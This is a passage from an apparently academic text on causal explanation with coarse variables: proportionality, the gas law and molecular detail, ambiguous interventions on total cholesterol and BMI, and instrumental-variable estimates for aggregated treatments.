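Franklin-Hall had anticipated a model with separate variables and raised two objections to it. The first was that a model could use "scarlet or cyan" in place of "red or not red" and do just as well. This objection no longer holds under the revised principle, because such a model leaves out the other shades. The second was that, once complicated models are considered, the best one will always be the most detailed, which also describes what happens inside the pigeon. Woodward's only answer to this is his restriction to explanations that somebody can actually produce.

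His test for merging may also rule out too much. A person can drink hemlock and arsenic together, so these are separate variables too, and "poison" merges them just as the long "or" merges food and tickling. Yet "he died of poison" is a good explanation. Woodward offers no general rule for when investigators may merge variables, and Rubenstein asks for precise criteria for telling causal pathways apart.

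### Removing detail until the model falls apart

Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, arrives at coarse explanations differently. He starts with a detailed causal model that guarantees the effect, then removes detail as long as the remaining model still guarantees it. For Sophie's peck, he can drop the exact position of the target and replace "scarlet" with "red". He cannot replace "red" with "coloured", because a coloured target does not guarantee a peck.

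Woodward thinks the extra detail about the shade is harmless as long as the rule that goes with it is correct. For Strevens, the detail makes no difference to the peck, so the explanation should leave it out. His account therefore preserves the claim that the coarse explanation is better. According to Rubenstein, Strevens also ties proportionality to the truth of causal claims, which makes overly specific causal claims false on his account. The physical details still have a more basic kind of causal influence.

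Without a further rule, removing detail would not stop at "red", since "a red target or a tickle" is less specific and also guarantees a peck. Strevens stops it by requiring the model to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways it could be realised must lead to the effect by similar processes. Every shade of red works through Sophie's eyes, and a tickle works through her skin, so a model that covers both is not cohesive. The verdict depends on facts about the pigeon, so if her brain processed dark and light reds very differently, "dark red" might not be too specific.

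Strevens suggests that physics determines which processes are similar. Brian Weatherson objects that good explanations in economics and psychology often cover physically unlike processes. Paying with shells and paying by cheque have little in common physically, so requiring physical cohesion would stop Gresham's law from covering both. Weatherson thinks that an explanation needs to be cohesive by the standards of its own science. Rubenstein, in *Cohesive proportionality*, defines cohesion by the similarity structure of a space of properties. In the space of colours, for example, the shades of red lie next to one another, and Rubenstein suggests that laws about colours may help to give that space its structure. This allows explanations involving money and minds to count as cohesive, but it relies on the higher-level sciences to determine which things are similar. Cohesion may therefore already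 assume which higher-level descriptions are good, and so fail to test them independently.

Guaranteeing the effect is also an awkward standard. J. L. Mackie described a sledgehammer flattening a chestnut when half the sledgehammer would have been enough. An explanation that keeps only what guarantees the flattening should mention some half of the hammer, not the whole. A red target doesn't strictly guarantee a peck either, because there is a tiny probability that it ejects a particle energetic enough to kill the pigeon before she moves. Strevens needs some notion of normal background conditions to exclude such cases.

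### Proportionality and the exclusion argument

List and Menzies used proportionality to answer Kim, and Lei Zhong made a similar proposal in 2014. McDonnell argues that this defence fails, because the truth reading on which it depends gives the wrong verdict on ordinary causal claims:

- Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Another poison would also have killed him.
- The window broke because Suzy threw a rock at it. A brick would have broken it too.
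- The baby woke because the dog barked. A slamming door would have woken it as well.

On the truth reading, all three claims seem to be false, since what killed Socrates was poison and what woke the baby was a loud noise. List and Menzies could reply that the hemlock fails their test only if another poison would have taken its place. McDonnell answers that the pigeon example has the same structure, and nothing in it implies that a crimson target would have replaced the scarlet one. It is also hard to believe that the truth of "hemlock killed Socrates" depends on which other poisons the jailer had.

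A defender could accept that ordinary causal claims are mostly false but useful. McDonnell therefore turns to a case on which philosophers of causation agree. Suzy picks up the only rock and breaks a window with it. If she had not thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Suzy's throw caused the window to break. But the window would have broken anyway, so her throw fails List and Menzies's test. The broader cause, "a child's throw", passes, so the test implies that it caused the break and Suzy's throw did not.

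Other theories handle this case easily. David Lewis counted the first event in a chain of dependence as a cause of the last. Here, the rock's position in mid-air depends on Suzy's throw, and the break depends on the rock's position, because by then Billy has no rock to throw. Someone who requires proportionality cannot accept this, since each link can be proportional while the first event is still too specific for the last. Woodward considers what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown and Billy had still done nothing. Zhong cannot consistently do that, because his treatment of the pigeon allows crimson to replace scarlet.

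The explanation reading avoids these problems. "Hemlock killed Socrates" is true, and "poison" may be the better explanation for some purposes. But on this reading "scarlet caused the peck" is also true, and so is "the firing caused her arm to rise". The neurons are still a cause, and Kim can still ask what the decision contributes. McDonnell concludes that proportionality is a mark of good explanation but does not answer an argument about causation. He thinks this may still give defenders of the special sciences much of what they want, since explanations in biology or economics might not reduce to physics even if all causal facts do.

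McDonnell's argument does not affect replies to Kim that do without proportionality, such as Bennett's, or the part of Yablo's reply that rests on the relation between a part and a whole. Suppose that a pigeon pecks at patches that are both red and round. A patch's being red and round is enough for the peck, but that does not make its redness irrelevant, because being red is part of being red and round. In the same way, being red is part of being scarlet. Yablo proposes that a decision is part of its neural realiser in this sense, so the realiser cannot make the decision causally irrelevant. He brings in proportionality only afterwards, as a reason to prefer the decision to the more specific neural state when somebody insists on naming a single cause. Kim's defenders can reply that the step from colours to minds needs its own argument, since it is much clearer that scarlet includes red than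 that a pattern of firing neurons includes a decision.

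## The temperature of a gas: when molecular detail stops mattering

A gas is a better case than a brain for studying when people can leave out fine detail without losing anything. Physicists know how the motions of molecules add up to the temperature of a gas, but nobody yet knows in detail how a pattern of firing neurons adds up to a decision.

Imagine a steel cylinder with a locked piston at one end and a volume of about 0.4 litres, roughly that of one cylinder in a car engine. At 300 kelvin (27°C) and ordinary atmospheric pressure, it holds about 10²² molecules of air. If somebody warms it to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by a tenth, as the ideal gas law predicts:

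*P* = *NkT*/*V*

Here *P* is the pressure, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the temperature in kelvin, *V* the volume and *k* a constant of nature. A full description of the molecules would need six numbers for each one, three for its position and three for its momentum. A computer printing a billion of these numbers a second would take about two million years to finish.

### How the detail drops out

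A gas exerts pressure because its molecules bounce off the walls. Suppose the cylinder has length *L* and a molecule of mass *m* travels along it at speed *u*. At the piston the molecule reverses direction, which transfers a momentum of 2*mu*, and it returns 2*L*/*u* seconds later. On average it pushes with a force of *mu*²/*L*. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules and dividing by the area of the piston gives

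*P* = *Nm*⟨*u*²⟩/*V*

where ⟨*u*²⟩ is the average of *u*² over all the molecules. If the molecules move equally in all directions, *kT* = *m*⟨*u*²⟩, and substituting this gives the gas law. So the pressure depends on the molecules' speeds only through an average, and it doesn't matter which molecules are the fast ones.

This is an example of conditional irrelevance. Woodward defines it by three conditions, which for the cylinder are:

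1. Some interventions on the temperature or the volume change the pressure.
2. Some interventions on the molecules change the pressure.
3. Once the temperature and volume are fixed, no further intervention on the molecules that is compatible with those values changes the pressure.

The second condition excludes details that never mattered, such as the colour of the cylinder's paint. The molecules do matter, but temperature and volume capture everything about them that affects the pressure.

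The third condition holds only approximately. Suppose each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or the right half of the cylinder, independently of the others. On average the left half contains *N*/2 molecules, with a typical deviation of (√*N*)/2, or 1/√*N* of the average.

| Number of molecules | Typical deviation from an even split | Chance that all are in the left half |
|---|---|---|
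| 4 | 50% | 1 in 16 |
| 100 | 10% | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |
| 10²² | 0.000000001% | about 1 in 10 to the power 3 × 10²¹ |

For 10²² molecules, the square root of the number is 10¹¹, so the typical deviation is one part in a hundred billion. The average of *u*² varies from one arrangement to another by about the same proportion. At atmospheric pressure, about 100,000 pascals, the pressure therefore varies by roughly a millionth of a pascal.

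A few arrangements of molecules depart from the gas law completely. If every molecule were in the half of the cylinder away from the piston, or moving parallel to the piston's surface, there would be no pressure on the piston at that moment, although the average energy and the volume would be unchanged. Woodward therefore describes the irrelevance of molecular detail as "almost but not quite true". More exactly, he says that it holds for all arrangements except a set of measure zero, meaning a set that takes up no room among the possibilities, as a single point takes up no length on a line. Arrangements in which every molecule moves exactly parallel to the piston form such a set. Those with every molecule in the far half do not, because their share is tiny but greater than zero, so it is safer to say that molecular detail is irrelevant to the pressure at a single moment for "almost all arrangements".

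These exceptions hardly affect causal claims about temperature. People usually warm a gas by putting its container somewhere hot, which does not select any special arrangement of molecules. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward accepts a coarse cause that has the same effect under almost all its realisers, and temperature meets this standard. Setting the temperature is therefore a well-defined macro intervention for practical purposes.

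As with the peg, conditional irrelevance holds for some effects but not others. Warming the gas by 30 degrees takes about 6 joules if the cylinder contains helium and about 10 if it contains nitrogen, although the two gases have the same pressure at each temperature. Classical physics predicts more than 14 joules for nitrogen because it implies that each molecule's two atoms take up energy by vibrating. Quantum mechanics explains why they hardly vibrate at these temperatures. Woodward therefore lists the heat capacities of gases among the effects that temperature and volume cannot explain.

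### Autonomy by degrees

When physicists discovered quantum mechanics, ecologists did not have to revise their accounts of migrating wildebeest, although wildebeest consist of particles that obey it. In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) asks how ecology can be so independent of physics. She thinks philosophers have made the question harder by considering only two answers. The first is that the independence is complete, but then facts about wildebeest could differ while all the physical facts stayed the same, which contradicts supervenience. The second is that it is merely apparent, but then ecologists' success in ignoring physics would look like luck.

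Her alternative is autonomy that comes in degrees, which she defines with probabilities. In her example, *A* is the fact that the water in a kettle boils, *B* is the fact that its temperature is 100°C, and *b* is the exact motion of its molecules:

- Pr(*A* given *b*) > Pr(*A*). The motion of the molecules is relevant to whether the water boils.
- Pr(*A* given *B* and *b*) ≈ Pr(*A* given *B*). Once the temperature is known, the motion makes almost no further difference.

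This definition does not mention interventions, so it applies to laws and to changes over time as well as to causes. The approximation sign allows for exceptions, which Robertson calls deviant microstates. Scientists can often exclude these by stating background conditions. The rule about kettles, for example, requires normal air pressure, since water boils at a lower temperature on Everest.

Autonomy in this sense is a property of particular facts, not of whole sciences. Evolutionary biology doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate, but Robertson says that explaining how they navigate requires it.

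Even the theory that governs the molecules can be an irrelevant detail, since physicists can derive the ideal gas law from either classical or quantum mechanics. This helps to explain why the founders of thermodynamics made progress while they were wrong about heat. Sadi Carnot believed that heat was a fluid, but physicists had to change surprisingly little of his analysis of the efficiency of heat engines when they learned that heat is molecular motion. The gas law is still incompatible with some theories of matter, and it fails for cold, dense gases, which need a quantum description.

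### Why such regularities exist

Not every system has useful coarse variables. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, point out that if microscopic details always mattered, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. They call this possibility "model chaos". Fodor had no explanation for why the world isn't like this.

In *Why High-Level Explanations Exist*, a 2024 chapter in the collection edited by Robertson and Wilson, Michael Strevens illustrates the puzzle with the Game of Life, a simulation in which a simple rule uses each square's neighbours to decide whether it is live or dead at the next step. One pattern of five live squares, the glider, moves diagonally forever. Another five-square pattern, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle down and by then has 116 live squares. The number of live squares is a coarse variable that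 is almost useless for predicting what happens next.

Gases are more predictable because the effects of their molecular details mostly cancel out. When one molecule slows down in a collision, another very probably speeds up elsewhere. Strevens argues that the same kind of explanation applies wherever many small, nearly statistically independent events drive the coarse behaviour, and the probability of each event depends only on coarse variables or fixed features of the system.

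Populations of animals can meet these conditions. Suppose each fox in a region has a one in ten chance of dying in a given year. Out of 10,000 foxes, about 1,000 will die, give or take 30. Out of 100 foxes, about 10 will die, give or take 3, so the details of each fox's life matter much more to the death rate. In real populations, old and sick foxes are more likely to die, but ecologists can add the numbers of old and sick animals to the model, and these are also coarse variables.

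The independence of the deaths is less obvious, since foxes compete for the same rabbits. Strevens replies that events can affect one another and still be statistically independent. If two tossed coins collide in mid-air, each may change how the other lands, but under a wide range of conditions, seeing one land heads doesn't help predict the other. He does not think cancelling out explains every regularity in the special sciences, and he expects social systems to need other explanations as well.

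Harjit Bhogal, in another chapter of the same collection, thinks that explaining regularities one at a time leaves out something general. In an example he borrows from Philip Kitcher, more boys than girls were born in London every year from 1623 to 1705. Even if somebody traced the physical history of each birth and added up the results, the pattern would still look like a huge coincidence. Similarly, separate explanations of regularities about gases, markets and foxes would not explain why there are regularities at so many levels.

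Bhogal's own answer starts from the huge number of possible variables. People could group the arrangements of molecules in endlessly many ways, and most of the resulting variables would be useless, but with so many, some are very likely to be related in simple ways. He suggests that a variable counts as natural in a special science because it belongs to a cluster whose members explain one another, as prices, preferences and demand do. If so, we should expect natural variables to obey regularities.

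This makes it likely that some coarse variables obey regularities, but it does not explain why temperature is one of them. People could feel hot and cold long before anyone had a gas law. Bhogal answers a similar objection by saying that we often become interested in a property, such as being a gene, only because of its role in a theory. He adds that love, which interests people anyway, does not seem to obey stable regularities. His answer suits genes better than temperature, because the cancelling out of molecular details explains the case of temperature more specifically.

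Once a car's mass is fixed to the nearest kilogram, the remaining grams are conditionally irrelevant to whether its passengers survive a crash. Yet nobody would say that the rounded mass belongs to a new level of description. In the collection's chapter *Levels Worth Having*, Eleanor Knox therefore requires coarse variables to be novel as well as robust. Robust variables stay the same when fine details change, and novel ones reveal a dependence that the finer variables obscure.

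Knox illustrates novelty with two equal weights on a line. A spring joins them, and another spring ties each one to a wall. Each weight's movement affects the other, so their equations are coupled. If *x* and *y* are their displacements from rest, then *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* each obey a simple separate equation, and the compression of the middle spring depends only on *x* − *y*. Knox does not count this as a new level, because moving either weight changes the new variables, so they are not robust. Temperature is both robust and novel, since most changes to individual molecules leave it the same, and its relation to pressure is hard to see in a list of the molecules' positions and momenta.

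### Would a complete physics explain more?

Someone with a complete physics and unlimited computing power could work out a gas's pressure at any temperature and volume, and also in the rare molecular arrangements for which the gas law fails. Interventionists hold that an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, the molecular explanation always seems deeper. Franklin-Hall concludes that coarse explanations come out as "uniformly impoverished". Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, raises the same problem and counts it against interventionism.

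Woodward again replies that an explanation must show what the phenomenon depends on. His example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Feynman had helped to create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, from which superconductivity presumably follows, but he lacked an account of the factors on which superconductivity depends. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later supplied one.

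One could object that this reply is only about human limitations. Woodward grants that our limitations affect which explanations we can produce, but he denies that the difference between displaying an explanation and knowing that one exists is subjective. Similarly, writing down a mathematical proof is objectively different from correctly asserting that one exists, and a written proof may be too long for any human to follow. This supports the distinction but does not show that someone who could display the molecular explanations would still need the coarse ones.

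A second reply, which does not depend on human limits, is that a complete physics would itself imply that, given the temperature and volume, nearly all the remaining molecular detail makes no difference to the pressure. The derivation of the gas law, for example, starts from bouncing molecules but needs only an average. For a system with model chaos, a complete physics would instead imply that no small set of coarse variables was enough. Everything follows from physics in both cases, so that fact cannot settle whether a coarse explanation leaves anything out.

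Weslake goes further, proposing that coarse explanations can be deeper than detailed ones because they apply to more possible systems, including physically impossible ones. The ideal gas law would hold in a world where molecules obeyed Newton's laws instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward doubts that such worlds matter, since the law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way. He thinks the comparison with a Newtonian world is useful only because it helps identify the general features of the actual quantum laws that produce the gas law.

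Conditional irrelevance therefore shows only that the coarse account of a gas's pressure is no worse than the molecular account. Strictly, the coarse account is very slightly worse, because it omits the rare exceptions and tiny fluctuations. Woodward accepts this conclusion and sees no need for a stronger one. Blanchard (2020) goes further in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, arguing that interventionism can explain why people prefer moderately abstract explanations.

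In other sciences the omitted detail may matter more. Woodward thinks facts about the brain probably affect much of human behaviour even when a person's psychological states are fixed. If so, an explanation that combines psychological and neural variables will be better than a purely psychological one.

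## Total cholesterol: one total, parts with opposite effects

Temperature can stand in for the molecules of a gas because nearly all arrangements with the same average energy produce the same pressure. Other coarse-grained variables add up parts that have opposite effects. The standard example is total cholesterol, which a blood test reports as one number. Several kinds of particle carry the cholesterol, and the example concerns two of them, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL).

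In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. Some diets mainly lower LDL and others mainly lower HDL, so experiments on diets give conflicting results that nobody can explain. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when it sets a variable's value without determining the underlying causes.

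### One instruction, two experiments

In their numerical version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 10 percent risk of heart disease if HDL is the kind that is high, and an 80 percent risk if it is LDL. In the imagined population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48 percent. Setting everybody's total to medium could therefore lower that rate to 10 percent or raise it to 80 percent.

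Spirtes and Scheines consider what a scientist should answer when asked for the effect of a medium total. The scientist could give both figures, weight them by how likely each realiser is, or reply that the question has no answer yet. One figure alone would mislead, but a randomised trial would produce only one. If the trial's drug worked by raising HDL, the trial would measure a risk of 10 percent. Its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have led to 80 percent, because randomisation makes the groups of patients comparable but every treated patient gets the same drug.

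Computer programs that infer causes from statistical patterns can make a similar mistake. In the example, HDL also causes an unrelated illness, Disease 1, and LDL causes Disease 2. Suppose a program has data on total cholesterol and the three diseases but not on HDL or LDL. If it assumes that no manipulation is ambiguous, it will wrongly conclude that changing the total has no effect on Disease 1. Raising the total by raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 from 20 to 90 percent. A program that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" instead.

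In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10, 30 or 80 percent for a low, medium or high total, whichever kind of cholesterol makes it up. Setting the total to medium is now a well-defined macro intervention for heart disease, but it is still ambiguous for Disease 1, because the conditional irrelevance seen in the gas example holds only for heart disease. Conditional irrelevance also requires two probabilities to match exactly. Programs of this kind usually assume that such matches do not happen by chance, so Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption.

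### Some interventions or all of them

A simple equation shows how far the ambiguity can go. Suppose that a person's risk, in arbitrary units, is

risk = 2 × LDL − 1 × HDL

Here are some ways to raise the total by one unit:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +2 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| +1/3 | +2/3 | 0 |
| +2 | −1 | +5 |
| −1 | +2 | −4 |

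If a share *s* of the increase comes from LDL, the risk changes by 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1. If neither kind of cholesterol can fall, *s* lies between 0 and 1, so the change in risk lies between −1 and +2. If one kind can fall while the other rises, the change can be any number.

Total cholesterol passes Woodward's minimal condition, since *some* intervention on it changes the risk, but it fails the stricter condition that *all* interventions which change the total from one value to another must change the risk in the same way. The average interest rate in Westfield also met only the minimal condition, but raising that average never increased house-building as long as neither lender cut its rate. Raising total cholesterol can either increase or reduce the risk, depending on the intervention, so someone who learns only that the total is a cause in the minimal sense does not know whether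 to raise it or lower it.

The stricter condition would also rule out smoking as a cause of cancer if some ingredients of cigarettes were more dangerous than others. An intermediate condition would require only that all the interventions move the effect in the same direction. That would still rule out total cholesterol but not smoking.

### When the parts add up

Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves a general result for linear models, in which each extra unit of a part has a fixed effect. Huang studies maps that show one average for each district, but the same algebra covers cholesterol. The result depends on which changes to the parts are permitted. Write *l* for a permitted change in LDL and *h* for the change in HDL that goes with it. Setting the total is a well-defined macro intervention if and only if there is a single number *b* such that, for every permitted pair of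 changes,

2*l* − *h* = *b*(*l* + *h*)

The left side is the change in risk, and the right side is *b* times the change in the total, so *b* is the effect of one extra unit of the total.

The proof turns on swaps. If two interventions lead to the same total, one can get from the first outcome to the second by exchanging some HDL for the same amount of LDL. Each unit exchanged raises the risk by 3 and leaves the total alone. If such swaps are possible, the total cannot settle the risk. A well-defined effect therefore requires one of two things:

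- If interventions can change the parts in any way, every part must have the same effect per unit.
- If the parts have different effects, something must restrict how interventions change them. When LDL and HDL always rise by equal amounts, for example, *b* is 1/2.

In Huang's example, as in Westfield, only one of two equally weighted parts affects the outcome, so the effect of changing the average depends on how the change is divided between them. The effect has a single value only under a rule for dividing the change, such as changing both parts by the same amount. That value depends partly on the rule, so people who divide the change differently cannot rely on it.

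### Choosing the mixture

One way to specify how an intervention sets a coarse variable is to assign each of its values a probability distribution over the detailed states that realise it. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) define macro interventions this way in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*. They show that the choice of distribution affects the size of the effect and can also determine whether the relation between two totals looks confounded.

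In their example, two identical shops each sell two products at different prices, and the owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the prices are $10 and $2, and sales of the two products vary independently and by the same amount. In the shops' records, each extra item sold then goes with $6 more revenue on average. Owner A sets a target for total sales and meets it with the mixture of products that normally goes with that total. She finds that each extra item brings in $6, as the records suggested. Owner B lets the expensive product sell as usual and advertises the cheap one until he reaches the target, so each extra item brings in only $2. He concludes that the records were misleading, as if a hidden factor had raised both sales and revenue. No hidden factor connects either product's sales with its revenue, and the apparent confounding comes from how he changed the total.

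Conversely, even if the detailed relations are confounded, an owner can sometimes choose a mixture that makes the totals look unconfounded, as long as the prices differ enough. When all the prices are the same, no mixture can hide the confounding.

Zhu and colleagues call Owner A's method a natural macro intervention. It sets the coarse variable to a value and draws the realisers from their existing distribution at that value. If nothing confounds the detailed relation, the effect of such an intervention equals the observed association, so a manager can predict it without knowing the detailed model. In the first cholesterol example, about 73 percent of people with a medium total have high LDL and the rest have high HDL. A natural intervention that set everyone's total to medium would therefore produce heart disease in 61 percent.

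That figure depends on the population. If high HDL were the more common condition, with 40 percent of people having it and 20 percent having high LDL, the bodily processes would be the same, but the natural effect of a medium total would be a risk of 29 percent. Zhu and colleagues accept this dependence. They point to gases in equilibrium, which have a natural distribution for physical reasons, since the molecules are distributed the same way whether someone sets the volume or only observes it. Nothing similar ensures that a drug changes LDL and HDL in the proportions in which people already have them.

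### What the drugs did

Some drugs change one kind of cholesterol much more than the other, and for LDL their results agree well. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010), in *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol*, combined 26 trials of statins with about 170,000 participants. Each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL cut the yearly rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 22 percent. Statins reduce how much cholesterol the liver makes, whereas the drug ezetimibe reduces how much the gut absorbs. Cannon and colleagues (2015), in *Ezetimibe Added to Statin Therapy after Acute Coronary Syndromes*, gave ezetimibe or a placebo to 18,144 patients who were already taking a statin. Average LDL was 54 milligrams per decilitre with ezetimibe and 70 with the placebo. Over seven years, 32.7 percent of the ezetimibe group had a major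 event, compared with 34.7 percent of the placebo group. This modest benefit is roughly in line with the statin trials for a reduction of that size. Because the two drugs work differently, the agreement is evidence that lowering LDL is close to a well-defined macro intervention for heart disease.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of a drug that raises HDL by blocking the transfer of cholesterol from HDL to other particles. All 15,067 patients took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72 percent and lowered LDL by 25 percent. Under the toy equation, both changes should have helped, but major cardiovascular events were 25 percent more frequent among patients who took torcetrapib, and deaths were 58 percent more frequent (93 against 59). The organisers stopped the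 trial early.

In a patient who started with an LDL of 80 and an HDL of 50, changes of this size would raise the sum of the two from 130 to about 146. But torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The drug could therefore have harmed patients by a route that bypassed cholesterol, though someone who tracked only the total might conclude that the trial had confirmed the danger of high cholesterol. Because of this other route, torcetrapib was not an intervention on HDL in Woodward's sense. This fault differs from ambiguity, because an ambiguous manipulation leaves open which parts of the total change, whereas torcetrapib changed something outside the total.

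A related drug, dalcetrapib, gives a cleaner test because it hardly changes LDL. In *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) gave the drug or a placebo to 15,871 patients. HDL rose by 31 to 40 percent on dalcetrapib and by 4 to 11 percent on placebo. Major events occurred in 8.3 percent of patients on dalcetrapib and 8.0 percent on placebo, a difference well within chance. This casts doubt on the protective effect of HDL in Spirtes and Scheines's example, at least for drugs of this type. Total cholesterol would remain ambiguous even if HDL had no effect, because in the toy equation raising the total through LDL would add 2 to the risk and raising it through HDL would add nothing.

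HDL cholesterol is itself a coarse-grained variable. It measures how much cholesterol a class of particles carries, and those particles differ in size and in how well they remove cholesterol from tissue. Each trial tests only its own drug, so the trials can't rule out that raising HDL cholesterol some other way might protect people.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have had the same argument about body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman objected to studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes. People can reach a BMI of 20 through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, and their risk of death may depend on which. If so, "how many people would have lived if their BMI had been 20?" has no answer until we specify how their BMI would have changed. Hernán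 and Taubman recommended studying the effects of diets or exercise instead.

The commentary *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* agrees with them. On its account, "without obesity" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether people would have lost weight from their waists or their hips, and evidence about heart disease suggests that this matters. BMI is then like total cholesterol, and its parts are fat in different places.

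Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that the demand for specific interventions has no natural stopping point. An hour of exercise a day could mean running, cycling or boxing, and running could mean sprints or longer distances. Exercise is therefore also ill-defined by the standard that Hernán and Taubman apply to obesity. If researchers had to settle whether all these forms of exercise have the same effect before asking about exercise, they could never begin.

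This is a good objection to demanding complete detail, but a well-defined effect requires only that the unspecified differences not affect the outcome. In an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) says, roughly, that setting an exposure to a value is well defined for a given outcome and population if each person would then have a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes where chance plays a part. For example, sprinters and distance runners can be grouped together if they would live equally long.

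Vandenbroucke and colleagues also object that researchers rarely know in advance whether such differences matter. That is true, but researchers can find out, and the best example comes from the same paper. High blood pressure has causes in the kidneys, the heart and the blood vessels, and drugs lower it by several mechanisms, but patients generally benefit whichever drug they take. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a similar proposal by Yanovski and colleagues for weight. Researchers would randomly assign people to treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If all the treatments improved health by similar amounts, it would be reasonable to credit the weight loss itself.

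Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that an effect need not be defined relative to a method of bringing about the change. In his theory, do(obesity = *x*) means an idealised change that sets obesity to *x* and leaves everything else alone, as if nature had altered the fat content of a muscle by 1 percent without any diet or exercise. People cannot change the pressure in a tyre without also changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, yet nobody doubts that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Pearl adds that such effects are useful because they carry over from one setting to another. Knowing what smoking does to the lungs can help a researcher predict the results of taxes, advertising bans and school programmes, each of which reduces smoking by a different route.

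Pearl grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a long list of measurements would describe better. His defence of obesity as a cause applies to that list, because once every relevant fact about a person's body is fixed, it may not matter how the body got that way. He also notes that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of effects instead of a single one. Setting a person's BMI to 20 is such an action, because many different bodies have that BMI. Pearl's theory therefore supports calling obesity a cause when researchers describe it in enough detail, but it also supports Hernán and Taubman's complaint about BMI.

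The remaining disagreement is about what epidemiology is for. Hernán and Taubman want estimates that tell a health department what to do. The educational note *Types of causes* defends research on states such as obesity as an earlier step in the process. Evidence that obesity causes disease leads researchers to look for mechanisms, which suggest treatments. A coarse variable can serve that purpose, but the number of deaths attributed to it does not show how many lives a particular diet would save.

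### Estimating the effect of a total

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask which of the many policies that affect a country's gross national product should count as an intervention on it. A similar problem arises with how people spend their day, because the hours of work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. Nobody can test the effect of more work on health without deciding which other activities to cut.

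Researchers who cannot run experiments often use an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes the treatment, is unrelated to the outcome's other causes, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Economists have used people's quarter of birth, which affects how long they must stay at school, to estimate the effect of education on wages. Medical researchers have used genes that affect BMI to estimate the effect of BMI on the heart.

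Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out what such an estimate measures when the treatment is a total. In a linear model, it equals the instrument's effect on the outcome through all the parts, divided by its effect on the total. In the toy equation, suppose one gene raises LDL by 3 units and HDL by 1. The risk rises by 5 and the total by 4, so the estimated effect is 5/4, or 1.25. Another gene raises LDL by 1 unit and HDL by 3. The risk falls by 1 and the total again rises by 4, so the estimate is −0.25. Each estimate correctly gives the effect of changing the total in the same proportions of LDL and HDL as that gene does.

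A policy will usually change the parts in other proportions. According to Tsao and colleagues, any causal claim about a total presupposes a distribution that describes how an intervention would divide the change among the parts, even if nobody states it. They find two main conditions under which the usual estimate gives the right answer for a policy:

- *Proportional aggregation.* Each part affects the outcome in proportion to its weight in the total. For a plain sum, this means that every part has the same effect per unit.
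- *An instrument-tuned intervention.* The policy changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did.

These correspond to the two ways of satisfying Huang's theorem, and Tsao and colleagues consider both unrealistic in most applications. For years of schooling, proportional aggregation would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises later wages as much as an extra year of high school. The alternative would require a government to reproduce the changes that a birthday rule happened to make for each subject at each age.

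Their simulations show how large the error can be. The simulated total had two parts that responded equally to the instrument. Each unit of the second part raised the outcome by 2, and the effect of the first part varied between simulations. The policy raised the first part by two units and lowered the second by one, so it raised the total by one. When both parts had an effect of 2, the policy's estimated and true effects were both 2. When the first part had an effect of −1, the estimate was that the policy would raise the outcome by 0.5, but it would actually lower it by 4. A larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5.

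An analyst who sees only the total may mistake the ambiguity for a different problem, an instrument that affects the outcome by an extra route, for which statisticians have remedies. Tsao and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed variables, a total with hidden parts can produce exactly the same data as a single treatment whose instrument also affects the outcome directly. The usual remedies still fail in general, because the correction needed depends on how the policy will change the parts, and past data on the total contain no information about that.

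## Laws and incentives: Sweden's change of driving side and a fine for late parents

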